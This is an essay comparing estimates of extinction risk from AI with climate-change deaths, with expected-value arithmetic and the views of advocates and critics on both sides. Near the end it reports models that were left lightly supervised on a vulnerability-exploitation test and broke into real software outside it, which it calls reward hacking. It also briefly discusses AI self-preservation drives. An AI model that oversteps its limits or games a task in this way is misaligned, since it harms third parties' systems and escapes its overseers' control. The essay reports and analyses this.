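The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Over twenty years that makes 5 million. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if p is the chance that AI kills all of them in the same period, the expected deaths are equal when:

p × 8.2 billion = 5 million

This gives a p of about 0.06 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,600. The table shows what happens above and below that break-even point.

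| Chance that AI kills everyone, 2030–2050 | Expected deaths from AI | Compared with 5 million climate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | about one-sixth |
| 0.06% | 5 million | equal |
| 1% | 82 million | 16 times |
| 5% | 410 million | 82 times |
| 10% | 820 million | 164 times |

Most people who have publicly warned of extinction from AI put the chance far above 0.06 per cent, which makes the expected deaths from AI much higher than those from climate change. Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that the chance is below 0.01 per cent should rank climate change first. People can disagree about the ranking in this way without getting the arithmetic wrong or being indifferent to human life.

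The break-even point depends heavily on which climate deaths one counts. The WHO's 2014 estimate included deaths from childhood undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress in older people. It left out deaths from river floods, water shortages, economic damage, and any migration or war that warming might provoke. The period also ends in 2050, when the world will still be getting hotter on current policies. If a fuller count came to 1 million deaths a year, the total would be 20 million and the break-even chance would rise to 0.24 per cent.

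Burning fossil fuels also kills millions of people through air pollution. Many policies that limit warming would also prevent these deaths, so they belong in a comparison of policies, even if they don't belong in a comparison of risks because warming doesn't cause them. Adding 3 million such deaths a year to the WHO's figure would bring the total to 65 million and the break-even chance to about 0.8 per cent, which is thirteen times the original figure but still below the chance many AI researchers give.

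Counting future people moves the break-even point the other way, because extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Adding 82 billion of them to the loss, ten times the present population, brings the break-even chance down to about 0.006 per cent. That is a small number of people compared with how many might live if life continued until the sun burns out, the prospect Benthall raises. Warming would harm future people too, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time and the seas will go on rising for thousands of years, but most of those people would still be born.

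Tractability can reverse the ranking without changing any of the probabilities. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 1 per cent, so that its expected deaths are 16 times those from climate change, and that a billion dollars spent on protecting people from heat and malaria would prevent 1 per cent of the 5 million expected climate deaths, saving 50,000 lives. To match that, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to remove about one part in 1,640 of the extinction risk. That may be easy, but research that proved irrelevant to the systems companies eventually built would remove none of the risk. The climate spending would then have been the better choice, even though AI was the larger danger.

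Ranking dangers by expected harm also involves a moral judgement. At the break-even point, it treats two dangers as equally bad, though one is almost certain to kill 5 million people and the other has a 0.06 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise kills nobody. Some people would save the 5 million first because their deaths are much more certain, and others would make preventing extinction the priority because nothing could make up for it.

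### How researchers arrive at the numbers

Estimates of AI risk and climate risk come from very different kinds of work. To estimate deaths from warming, researchers start from observed relationships, such as how death rates among older people rise on hot days. They apply these to the temperatures that climate models project, then subtract the deaths they would expect without further warming. The method can go badly wrong when conditions move outside what researchers have observed, and it misses causes of death that nobody has modelled. But other researchers can check each step and compare the results with what happens during the next heatwave.

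A p(doom) is a personal judgement that nobody can check in this way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an estimate of 99 per cent from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If LeCun's figure is taken as 0.01 per cent, S is nearly 10,000, and expected deaths in the worked example would range from 820,000 to more than 8 billion.

Those are two outspoken individuals, and surveys give a better idea of what the field thinks. The AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers produced the 5 per cent median that The Spectator Australia quoted, but roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. A large minority of respondents would therefore find a ranking based on the median too cautious.

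Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. He sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, and 111 replied, rating their agreement with nine statements. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because people can exaggerate a real danger. Some of the same respondents were among the 42 per cent who thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

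The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that someone could always switch it off, while those who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The least worried were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources. Field concludes that explaining such concepts more clearly would help. It may, but the correlation doesn't establish whether familiarity leads to worry, since people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated.

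There appears to be no comparable survey of climate scientists' own estimates of the probability that warming will end civilisation. People who compare p(doom) with climate forecasts therefore tend to compare AI researchers' own estimates with what other people have inferred from climate research.

A personal estimate can also change quickly. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira interviewed the economist Noah Smith, who had raised his estimate tenfold after thinking about new kinds of AI system. A change of that size can reverse the ranking for anyone who begins at 0.01 per cent. The interview describes Smith's main scenario as much worse than COVID-19, which need not mean extinction, so his number may not be comparable with Hubinger's.

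Some critics think such risks should not be given numbers at all. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe and see the same apparent precision in talk about AI. They would rather trace the steps by which a disaster could happen. They still expect AI to be dangerous, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Bhattacharya and Bera, who rank climate change first, called estimates of 10 to 25 per cent "unscientific in their mathematical basis" but added that people should take odds that high seriously.

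Hattiangadi and colleagues go further and say that any rational p(doom) should be minuscule. They criticize a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which predicts that companies will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that an intelligence explosion will follow. They object that progress in AI depends on hardware, data, the design of training environments and other things all at once, and that a bottleneck in any of them could stop it. Progress might also require discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. In their view, nobody can say how to build AGI, and AI systems' ability to write and debug programs is hardly evidence that they will figure out how to build it themselves.

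These are good reasons not to be confident that AGI will arrive by 2028. They are weaker reasons for assigning a minuscule probability, because not knowing the route to AGI doesn't show that it is far away. Climate change comes first in the worked example only if "minuscule" means less than about 0.06 per cent over twenty years, and general doubts about bottlenecks can't establish a number that low. A later date for AGI would also only postpone the danger. If a forecast of catastrophe requires a precise roadmap, so does the claim by Hattiangadi and colleagues that climate change is an existential risk.

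Intuitions about risk depend partly on familiarity, so they are not a reliable substitute for estimates. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones", which is why people worry more about flying than driving. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that people come to regard gradual changes as normal. Both tendencies would make AI feel more alarming than climate change even if the two were equally dangerous. Baum added that an AI disaster could also be gradual, if people kept automating one process after another until everything depended on a system that then failed. People might get used to that danger as they have to warming.

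Broad and Metz also give an example of a high L with a low p. A gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could in theory end human life, yet hostile states have long been suspected of holding it and no such catastrophe has happened. The possible loss is total, but deterrence and the difficulty of spreading the bacteria keep the probability low. Similarly, someone who shows that a superintelligence could kill everyone has established L but still has to argue for p.

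### Whether climate change is an existential risk

The worked example assumes that climate change kills millions but humanity survives. Katherine Richardson, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, thinks it dangerous to assume that anyone knows what a hotter world will be like. She studies planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth stays hospitable to people. She told Harlan that most human progress, from the Stone Age to the Renaissance, took place within a narrow range of temperatures, and that nobody can be sure people would thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. She worries about feedback, in which warming causes more warming. Melting Arctic ice exposes dark water that absorbs more heat, and plants weakened by a harsher climate may take up less carbon dioxide. She warned that people could lose control of this process, much as others warn about AI.

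Her remarks directly challenge Gates, who expects people to live and thrive in most places. They are weaker evidence for extinction, because a civilisation can stop thriving long before it disappears. They mainly reduce confidence in the estimate of 5 million deaths. If the world is heading for temperatures that no farming society has experienced, that estimate covers only the part of the future that most resembles the past, and the losses outside it could be much larger.

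80,000 Hours' *Climate change* makes the best-known argument that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. It judges climate change hundreds of times less likely to do so directly than dangers such as catastrophic pandemics, but still counts work on it among the best ways to improve the long-term future. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, put the direct risk at about 1 in 10,000 and stood by the figure when readers challenged it. He argued that each route to extinction needs many rare events to happen together. If a route has five independent steps, each with a 1 in 5 chance, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 3,125. Hilton acknowledged that there may be many such routes, whose probabilities add up, but he thought that even a large catastrophe would fall far short of an existential one.

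Most of the dispute is about indirect risk. Warming might damage harvests, drive people from their homes and raise tension between countries with nuclear weapons. Its contribution to some other catastrophe is then the difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(catastrophe with warming) − P(catastrophe without it)

If warming raised the chance of a civilisation-ending war from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, it would add 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. 80,000 Hours allows about that much for all the indirect risk from climate change, based on a guess that the indirect risk is at most ten times the direct risk. A danger with almost no direct route to extinction could still make several others much worse, and nobody can observe a world without warming to measure the effect.

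One reply is that researchers who study civil wars agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty and weak government, though they disagree about the future. Food production may also keep growing as farming improves, even in a hotter world, although averages can hide the sudden shortages that start riots. Anyone who counts indirect effects for climate change also has to count them for AI, which could set off a war between great powers by giving one of them a sudden advantage. Adding up the totals also risks counting the same war twice, once under climate change and once under nuclear weapons.

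Émile Torres, a philosopher and leading critic of longtermism, attacks the comparison on different grounds. Longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, and much of the literature on existential risk takes it for granted. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres accepts that runaway warming is unlikely but expects lethal heatwaves, megadroughts, famines, mass migration and war even without it, and quotes a warning of "untold suffering" from a paper that more than 11,000 scientists signed. In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres cited the opinions of several leading climate researchers to argue that longtermists underestimate warming. Those opinions deserve attention, but Torres chose which researchers to include, so they may not represent the field.

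The moral objection doesn't depend on those experts. If the only loss that really matters is the loss of humanity's whole future, a famine that kills 100 million people weighs almost nothing beside a small chance of extinction, because the survivors' descendants could still fill the centuries ahead. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, and it is a fair reason to distrust rankings that rely on future generations. But it doesn't settle the order, because the worked example gave no weight to people not yet born and AI still came first at any probability above about 0.06 per cent. A reader who rejects longtermism can therefore still rank AI above climate change, but has to believe that the danger to people alive today is at least that large.

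## Climate advocates' objections

### Climate change is already killing people

Torres objects to the moral theory behind many rankings, but the climate advocates who responded to the alarm of September 2026 argued mostly from that summer's deaths. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental politics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made this argument in mid-September. According to Harlan, she wrote that the existential threat from climate change, unlike the one from AI, is not hypothetical, because warming is killing people now. She cited the summer's heatwaves in Europe and a glacier collapse in Nepal in August.

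The heatwaves support her argument well. The New Republic reports that four record-breaking heatwaves in Europe caused at least 35,000 excess deaths, and that the United Kingdom had 2,700 heat-related deaths during heatwaves in May and June. Hot weather has always killed people, so warming did not cause all of these deaths, but it makes such summers hotter and more frequent. The glacier collapse, which sent a flood through the mountains between Nepal and Tibet, is a less certain example. Service95 cautions that scientists will need time to establish what part climate change played, though they know that warming destabilises rock and ice at high altitude.

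In Mint's climate newsletter, Bhattacharya and Bera said in their headline that people should fear climate change more than an AI apocalypse. They were replying to reports of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI would destabilise civilisation, or even end all human life, in about a decade. They objected that these odds are unscientific. Their ranking depends heavily on that objection, because if the odds were right, expected deaths from AI would far exceed those from warming. The headline's image of a house on fire suits a danger that has already begun, but the fact that an AI catastrophe has yet to happen is not a reason to ignore the risk.

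The usual reply is that the number of people dying now does not show how large a future risk is. Heat kills people every summer and nobody has died in a nuclear war since 1945, but few would conclude that governments can relax about nuclear weapons. "Hypothetical" can mean that something has not happened yet or that there is little reason to expect it. Extinction by AI is hypothetical in the first sense, as any future extinction is. To rank AI lower on these grounds, an advocate has to show that there is little reason to expect extinction by AI.

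One possible reason, according to Harlan, is that even the boldest forecasts of extinction often omit how it would happen. An AI system might design a germ, set off nuclear weapons, or seize infrastructure while people slowly ran out of food and medicine. Missing detail should lower confidence in a forecast, but it does not bring the probability close to zero, because the forecasters think any of several routes would be enough.

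Stokes's comparison is also uneven. Deaths from heat are real, but a climate collapse from which humanity never recovers is as much a forecast as extinction by AI. Climate change has done far more harm so far. Heat killed tens of thousands of people in Europe in one summer, while the drone strike that alarmed The Spectator Australia killed three. Comparing the worst that each danger could do still means arguing about probabilities.

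Climate advocates have a particular reason to be wary of dismissing a danger as hypothetical, because they have spent decades asking governments to act on forecasts. Meditations in Emergency's *A Million Warnings and One Huge Invitation* dates the warnings at least to 1988, when the scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that the planet was warming. Most of the deaths that advocates now cite were then far in the future. The flood in Nepal was also once a forecast. A Common Dreams essay about it is by a writer who had reported from Tibet 20 years earlier on the threat from melting ice, which scientists already understood well.

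Bregman uses this history to criticize his own side. He recalls that people who denied global warming first conceded that the planet was warming but not that people were to blame, then accepted that people were to blame but said it wouldn't be so bad. He now hears similar excuses from liberals talking about AI. The parallel is limited, because Hansen had temperature records and well-understood physics to support him, and nobody has comparable evidence for superintelligence.

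Governments still have a duty to the people who are dying now, whether AI risk or climate change ranks first. Next summer's heat will kill older people unless someone opens cooling centres and checks on those who live alone.

### Competition for political attention

Stokes also complained that AI was taking up everyone's attention and that many people had conveniently forgotten how urgent climate change was. Harlan describes climate advocates as competing for limited political attention. His report appeared the week world leaders were gathering at the United Nations, and some people feared that the leaders would neglect warming even as it got worse. The Star reprinted the report as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), with a summary above it that says of the two dangers that "one of them has raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

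Advocates can find unexpected support for this objection in Hinton's argument that climate policy lacks only political will. If he is right, political attention is what climate policy most needs to keep. A government is unlikely to close coal plants or tax carbon unless voters and ministers stay focused on the subject, whereas AI alignment researchers can make progress without public attention.

Harlan's main example was a meeting that week between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries emit more greenhouse gas than any others. He expected the two presidents to discuss AI safety and thought climate change was unlikely to be on the agenda. Trump calls climate change a hoax and would probably have kept it off the agenda even without AI to discuss, although one subject can push out another at a summit that lasts a few hours. Climate change had also been getting less news coverage for some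 time, as Kamenetz pointed out in March 2026 in *The most important thing we're not talking about*, which lists AI as only one of many crises that had crowded it out.

Those who rank AI first mostly reply, as The Spectator Australia's writer did, that they want proportion, not silence about the climate. Hopkins likewise said that climate change should not take a back seat. The best support for their reply is a comparison of what governments have done about each danger. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026), written for the Ethics Centre in Australia, lists forty years of work on climate change, including the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and rules that require listed Australian companies to disclose their climate risks. Chatonsky admits that none of it is enough, but thinks the world is barely taking AI risk seriously.

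A climate advocate could accept every item on Chatonsky's list and still object that the response to climate change can be many times larger than the response to AI and yet far too small for the problem. Current pledges fall far short of the cuts in UNEP's best pathway. Calling for proportion also assumes that somebody knows the right proportions, and people who disagree about the ranking will disagree about those too.

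AI could get more attention without climate change getting less, because newspapers and parliaments spend much of their time on subjects that threaten nobody's survival. Climate advocates have good reason to worry about losing attention they already struggle to get, but that worry justifies defending climate coverage rather than opposing prominent coverage of AI.

### The appeal of an imagined catastrophe

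Margi Prideaux, who writes the newsletter Radically Local, thinks people fear AI more than climate change because of the way they imagine disaster. Her January 2026 essay, *CLIMATE BURNS LOUDER THAN AI*, describes an afternoon with friends from her neighbourhood, one of whom said people should be more afraid of AI than of climate change. They had all lived through a wildfire about five years earlier, but it had spared her friends' homes, and she could see their memories of it fading. She called AI a "scarecrow" that distracted people while a fire consumed the field.

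Prideaux (2026) returned to the subject in October, in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, after another local gathering. She writes that a few of those present were frightened for people they knew in Nepal who weren't answering their phones after the flood, which had already dropped out of the headlines. In her account, others crowded round a phone to look at a meme that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at 10 per cent, and they sounded alarmed but also excited.

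Warming might understandably hold people's attention less well. Meditations in an Emergency contrasts earthquakes, whose collapsed buildings bring urgent calls for rescue, with heatwaves, which "kill quietly in this home and that". Often nobody can tell at once that heat was the cause. People also tire of a danger that lasts for decades. Seth Baum told Harlan that ordinary people do not want to think about climate change all the time.

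Climate advocates and people worried about AI both say the public neglects their concern because the other one makes a better story. A writer in The Spectator Australia, for example, thought AI got so little coverage because climate change made the better story. Both sides may be right about different audiences, or about the same audience in different months. Neither explanation shows how dangerous AI or warming is, because how compelling a story is doesn't determine whether it is true.

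Prideaux's argument about standards of proof is stronger. She traces the 10 per cent figure to a 2025 survey in which 272 AI experts estimated the worst harms of the next five years. For many kinds of risk, they put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10 per cent or more. But the researchers did not ask about extinction. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

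Climate change already does damage on this scale. Prideaux cites losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, and an estimate that just one of its effects killed 96,893 people in a single year. Kamenetz puts the damage from the 2025 Los Angeles fires at $53 billion, more than half the threshold for losses. At the WHO's projected rate of 250,000 deaths a year, warming would pass the threshold for deaths in just over four years. Prideaux finds it galling that harm of this size sounds apocalyptic when AI might cause it, while people treat the same harm from climate change as evidence of a problem they are still debating.

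She is right to complain about the double standard, and right that the survey does not predict extinction. But the meme may have come from Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, which almost exactly matches the claim in the meme. If so, the mistake was passing off one researcher's opinion as an established figure. Correcting it would give people less reason to be sure of the number, but would not show that Hubinger was wrong.

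Prideaux objects to which danger her neighbours choose to think about, but she does not think AI is harmless. She mentions an older study in which some AI experts put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at more than 10 per cent, either within a century or with no time limit, and says the risk makes her stomach turn.

### Ranking climate change first and still opposing AI

Bill McKibben, a climate advocate, takes that concession far. In 1989 he published *The End of Nature*, one of the first books about global warming for general readers, and in 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. In an October 2026 newsletter essay, he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" that the world he was born into has faced, and then spends most of the essay on AI.

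McKibben notes that serious people, many of whom work at the leading AI companies or recently left them, believe AI has a real chance of killing most or all of humanity. He also reports Bill Gates's view that it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone, and that a billion deaths was a better guess. McKibben considers these good reasons to "pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can". He argues that nobody should build something that realistically threatens billions of lives.

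This argument does not depend on whether AI or climate change is worse. McKibben sets a limit on the danger that people may impose on others, and he thinks AI exceeds it. Similarly, a city would refuse to license an unsafe chemical plant even if the one across the river were more dangerous. His use of Gates's guess also shows that the case for stopping does not require extinction. Even a 0.5 per cent chance of a billion deaths amounts to 5 million expected deaths, which equals the climate deaths in the worked example.

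The argument is weakest in its use of the word "realistically". McKibben relies largely on people inside the industry for his view of the danger, and a reader who trusts Yann LeCun's estimate instead would not think that AI had crossed the limit. Stopping would also mean giving up AI's possible benefits, including those for the climate. Harlan mentions better disaster warnings and work to protect the low-lying Maldives from the sea.

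McKibben answers that people were making progress without AI and have no need to go faster. Human intelligence was enough to invent solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, he writes, and the obstacles to using them are mostly political. His argument is persuasive for energy, where governments already have cheap technology they could use, but less so for medicine, because someone with an incurable disease has an obvious reason to want faster research.

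He also describes a loss that a count of deaths would not include. In *The End of Nature* he mourned the disappearance of any place that people had not altered, and he now sees AI as a similar attack on the meaning of human work. His smallest example is AI systems that imitate *New Yorker* cartoonists, including their signatures. He also quotes a letter in which leading mathematicians protested against the use of AI to solve their problems, because years of training are meant to produce understanding and new questions as well as answers. He may find it natural to oppose AI and fossil fuels together because he fears what both take from people who survive.

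Other climate advocates link the two issues for more practical reasons. AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency, and technology companies sell AI tools that help oil companies extract more oil. *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, an interview by Roberts, discusses the sale of these tools.

The futurist and longtime climate writer Alex Steffen also takes the insiders' fears seriously. In *Is AI digital coal?* (2026), he describes a growing sense of crisis over AI and asks whether his methods for thinking about a warming world could help people live through it.

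## AI critics' objections

AI ethics researchers and other critics of the industry mostly object that talk of extinction protects companies whose products are already doing harm. Many also cite climate change, either as an example of a real danger or as one of the harms that AI companies are making worse.

### Luccioni's reply to the extinction statement

Sasha Luccioni was a research scientist and climate lead at Hugging Face when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* quotes her as saying that it was misleading to put existential risk from AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics". She said those risks were concrete and already affecting millions of people, while the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical".

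The statement named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, so Luccioni was partly objecting to a comparison the signatories had not made. This matters because her objection would also rule out nuclear war, which is hypothetical too.

According to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, tweeted that global warming and nuclear weapons were the "real, existing risks". Unlike nuclear warheads, superintelligence doesn't exist yet. That is a good reason to put less confidence in estimates of AI risk, but not to assume that the risk is small.

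Luccioni also suspected the companies' motives. She thought the statement helped firms like OpenAI divert public attention from whether people had consented to the use of their data, whether the systems were legal, and how much false information they produced. She posted charts showing that Google's electricity-related emissions had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether its language models had caused the increase. The charts couldn't show that, and Bard, the model Vice mentions, wasn't released until 2023. But she was right to watch AI's electricity use, which has grown very quickly since.

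Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt". In her view, it made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from biased systems, exploited workers, surveillance and the theft of creative work. When she spoke to the BBC in May 2026, she listed environmental damage first. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

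Deborah Raji, a computer scientist then at Mozilla, asked why something had to be an existential risk to matter. Her question applies to climate change as much as to biased software. If people accept that only extinction risks deserve the highest priority, climate advocates have to argue that warming could end humanity, even though the deaths it is already causing should be reason enough to act.

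### Whose existence is at risk

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, lost her job at Google in 2019 partly for organising employees against a Pentagon contract. In the week Hinton resigned, she argued that the corporations controlling AI were a bigger danger than machines becoming conscious (Fast Company Middle East, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) similarly found that the greatest risks in the history of technology came from the people in control.

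Whittaker also objected to how people use the word "existential". In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that under some of these arguments, a risk effectively counts as big enough to care about only once it threatens the most privileged people. She lists people already at risk, including low-wage workers, disabled people and those in countries "on the cusp of climate catastrophe".

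Whittaker is talking about the existence of particular people and communities, whereas existential risk concerns humanity as a whole. Extinction would kill the poor along with everyone else, so someone who worries about it is not necessarily favouring the privileged. But the flood in Nepal, which soon left the headlines, suggests she has a point about which dangers the public treats as emergencies.

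The same difference in meaning came up when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru talked to Elon Musk in 2015. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that she had asked Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. His answer is fair on the strict definition of existential risk, but it considers only the size of the loss and leaves out its probability.

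Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In a 2026 Wired interview quoted by Salon, she called AI-powered weapons the "really existential" issue. She also said that the climate catastrophe was real and that what technology companies were building could make it worse. She thinks the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from both, and from employers who use AI as an excuse to cut jobs.

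### Whether the builders are experts on the danger

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball asked why the press was so ready to believe Coxon. Ball wrote in Prospect that October that journalists assumed that since Coxon and Hubinger were making the technology, "surely they know best". He thought the AI industry had set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work the public could not understand. He quoted Bender's complaint that interviewers readily believe both enthusiastic and terrified industry figures but put critics in the "sceptics box".

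Ball is right that building a language model does not make someone an expert on its effects on society. A forecast of extinction depends on how governments would react, how hard it is to make a biological weapon in practice, and how closely machine intelligence resembles human intelligence. Engineers have no special authority on any of these. Ball gives the example of Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, who said that people are "just next-word predictors too" when they speak. Ball remarks that this would surprise linguists and cognitive scientists.

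Most scientists who forecast global warming don't work for the companies that sell coal and oil, so the public can compare the industry's claims with independent research. But AI companies own the most advanced AI systems and employ many of the people best able to study them. This makes outside expertise harder to get and, as Bender and Ball both argue, more valuable.

*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its opening summary, that most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Some of AI's founders expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades, and they were badly wrong. But Hinton, by his own account, made the opposite mistake and expected such machines too late. A poor record of prediction is a reason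 to widen the range of possible dates at both ends.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, treats Coxon more carefully. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but defends Coxon against people who had attacked his character or dismissed him as an entry-level employee. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could describe what many people there think, though some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. He was therefore a good witness when he reported that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger confirmed this, but his report doesn't establish that they are right.

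Critics need relevant knowledge too. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that the industry has massively exaggerated what its products can do. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that their picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but is now out of date, and that they admit they don't use the technology. Critics can measure a data centre's emissions without using a chatbot, but to argue that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, they need to know what current systems can do.

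### The race to build AGI as the greater danger

In Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna argue that robots will not take over the world, but that building them will make the climate crisis much worse. They also say that chip production contaminates the ground with long-lasting chemicals, and that backup generators for data centres are likely to cause respiratory illness in some of the poorest parts of the United States.

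Hattiangadi and colleagues, six researchers writing in Tech Policy Press on November 4, 2026, develop this into a full reversal of the ranking. They compare the danger of AGI with the danger of the race to build it, and conclude that the race is worse. Their argument has five premises:

1. A high p(doom) depends on companies achieving AGI soon.
2. Nobody has good reason to expect that, so any rational p(doom) is minuscule.
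3. Climate change is itself an existential risk.
4. The race increases demand for energy, which suppliers will meet mostly with fossil fuels, and so could bring a climate tipping point closer.
5. AGI is unlikely to arrive in time to solve the climate crisis, even if it could.

The fifth premise addresses a common defence of the industry, that AI will eventually offset its emissions by inventing better ways to cut them. Companies would be adding to emissions now in exchange for help that may come too late. This reply is persuasive if AGI is far away, but if AGI were close enough to help in time, the second premise would be harder to defend.

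The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also seems to count against the second premise, since many people took it as a sign that AI was slipping out of control. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI responsible. They say the company trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision on a test that involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models broke into real software outside the test. The six researchers call this reward hacking, or performing a task in a way its designers did not intend, and point out that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can do it.

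The critics are right that OpenAI was responsible and that what happened can be explained without a rebellious machine. But this is limited comfort, because a system without intentions can still be dangerous if it keeps pursuing a task past the limits its makers meant to set. And if a leading company left such a system poorly supervised for weeks, that is a reason to worry about what the company will do with a more capable one.

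The fourth premise is the hardest to defend at the size the argument requires. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030. Suppose that it also caused 3 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions for ten years. A year of the world's emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02°C to peak warming, so AI would add:

0.03 × 0.02°C × 10 = 0.006°C

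This could bring a tipping point slightly closer, but it accounts for very little of the difference between 2.8°C and 1.5°C. A similar calculation can test the ranking. Toby Ord estimates that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. On that estimate, if AI is responsible for 3 per cent of the risk, its share is about 1 in 33,000. The race would then be the greater existential danger only if the chance of a catastrophe from AGI were below 1 in 33,000. The threshold would be higher for someone who thinks warming is much more dangerous than Ord does, but doubting that AGI is near is hardly enough reason to put its risk below one in tens of thousands.

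AI's indirect effect on the climate could be larger than its direct effect. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), the author and climate campaigner Naomi Klein argues that the race to build ever bigger systems is giving the fossil fuel industry a lifeline just as markets for renewable energy are emerging. A gas plant built for a data centre may run for decades, and an industry with rich new customers can resist climate policy for longer. AI's share of energy use does not measure these effects.

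Slowing the AI race would reduce both dangers, whichever ranks higher. People who fear superintelligence want more time to make it safe, and people who fear warming want fewer data centres running on gas.

### The distraction argument

Many of these critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from more deserving issues. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that anyone who builds regulations around "a future fantasy" will lose sight of where the real power lies. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries overshadows discrimination by algorithms and the power of a few companies.

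The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the gravest example of what people may be overlooking. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other automated systems to track them to their family homes. These systems did what their users wanted, so people debating machines that escape human control can easily miss them.

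Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a philosopher would, so that readers can examine each step. They reconstruct it from articles and interviews rather than attribute it to any one critic:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
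   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

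Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. More investment also wouldn't have to distract anyone from current problems, since companies could spend some of it on fixing them.

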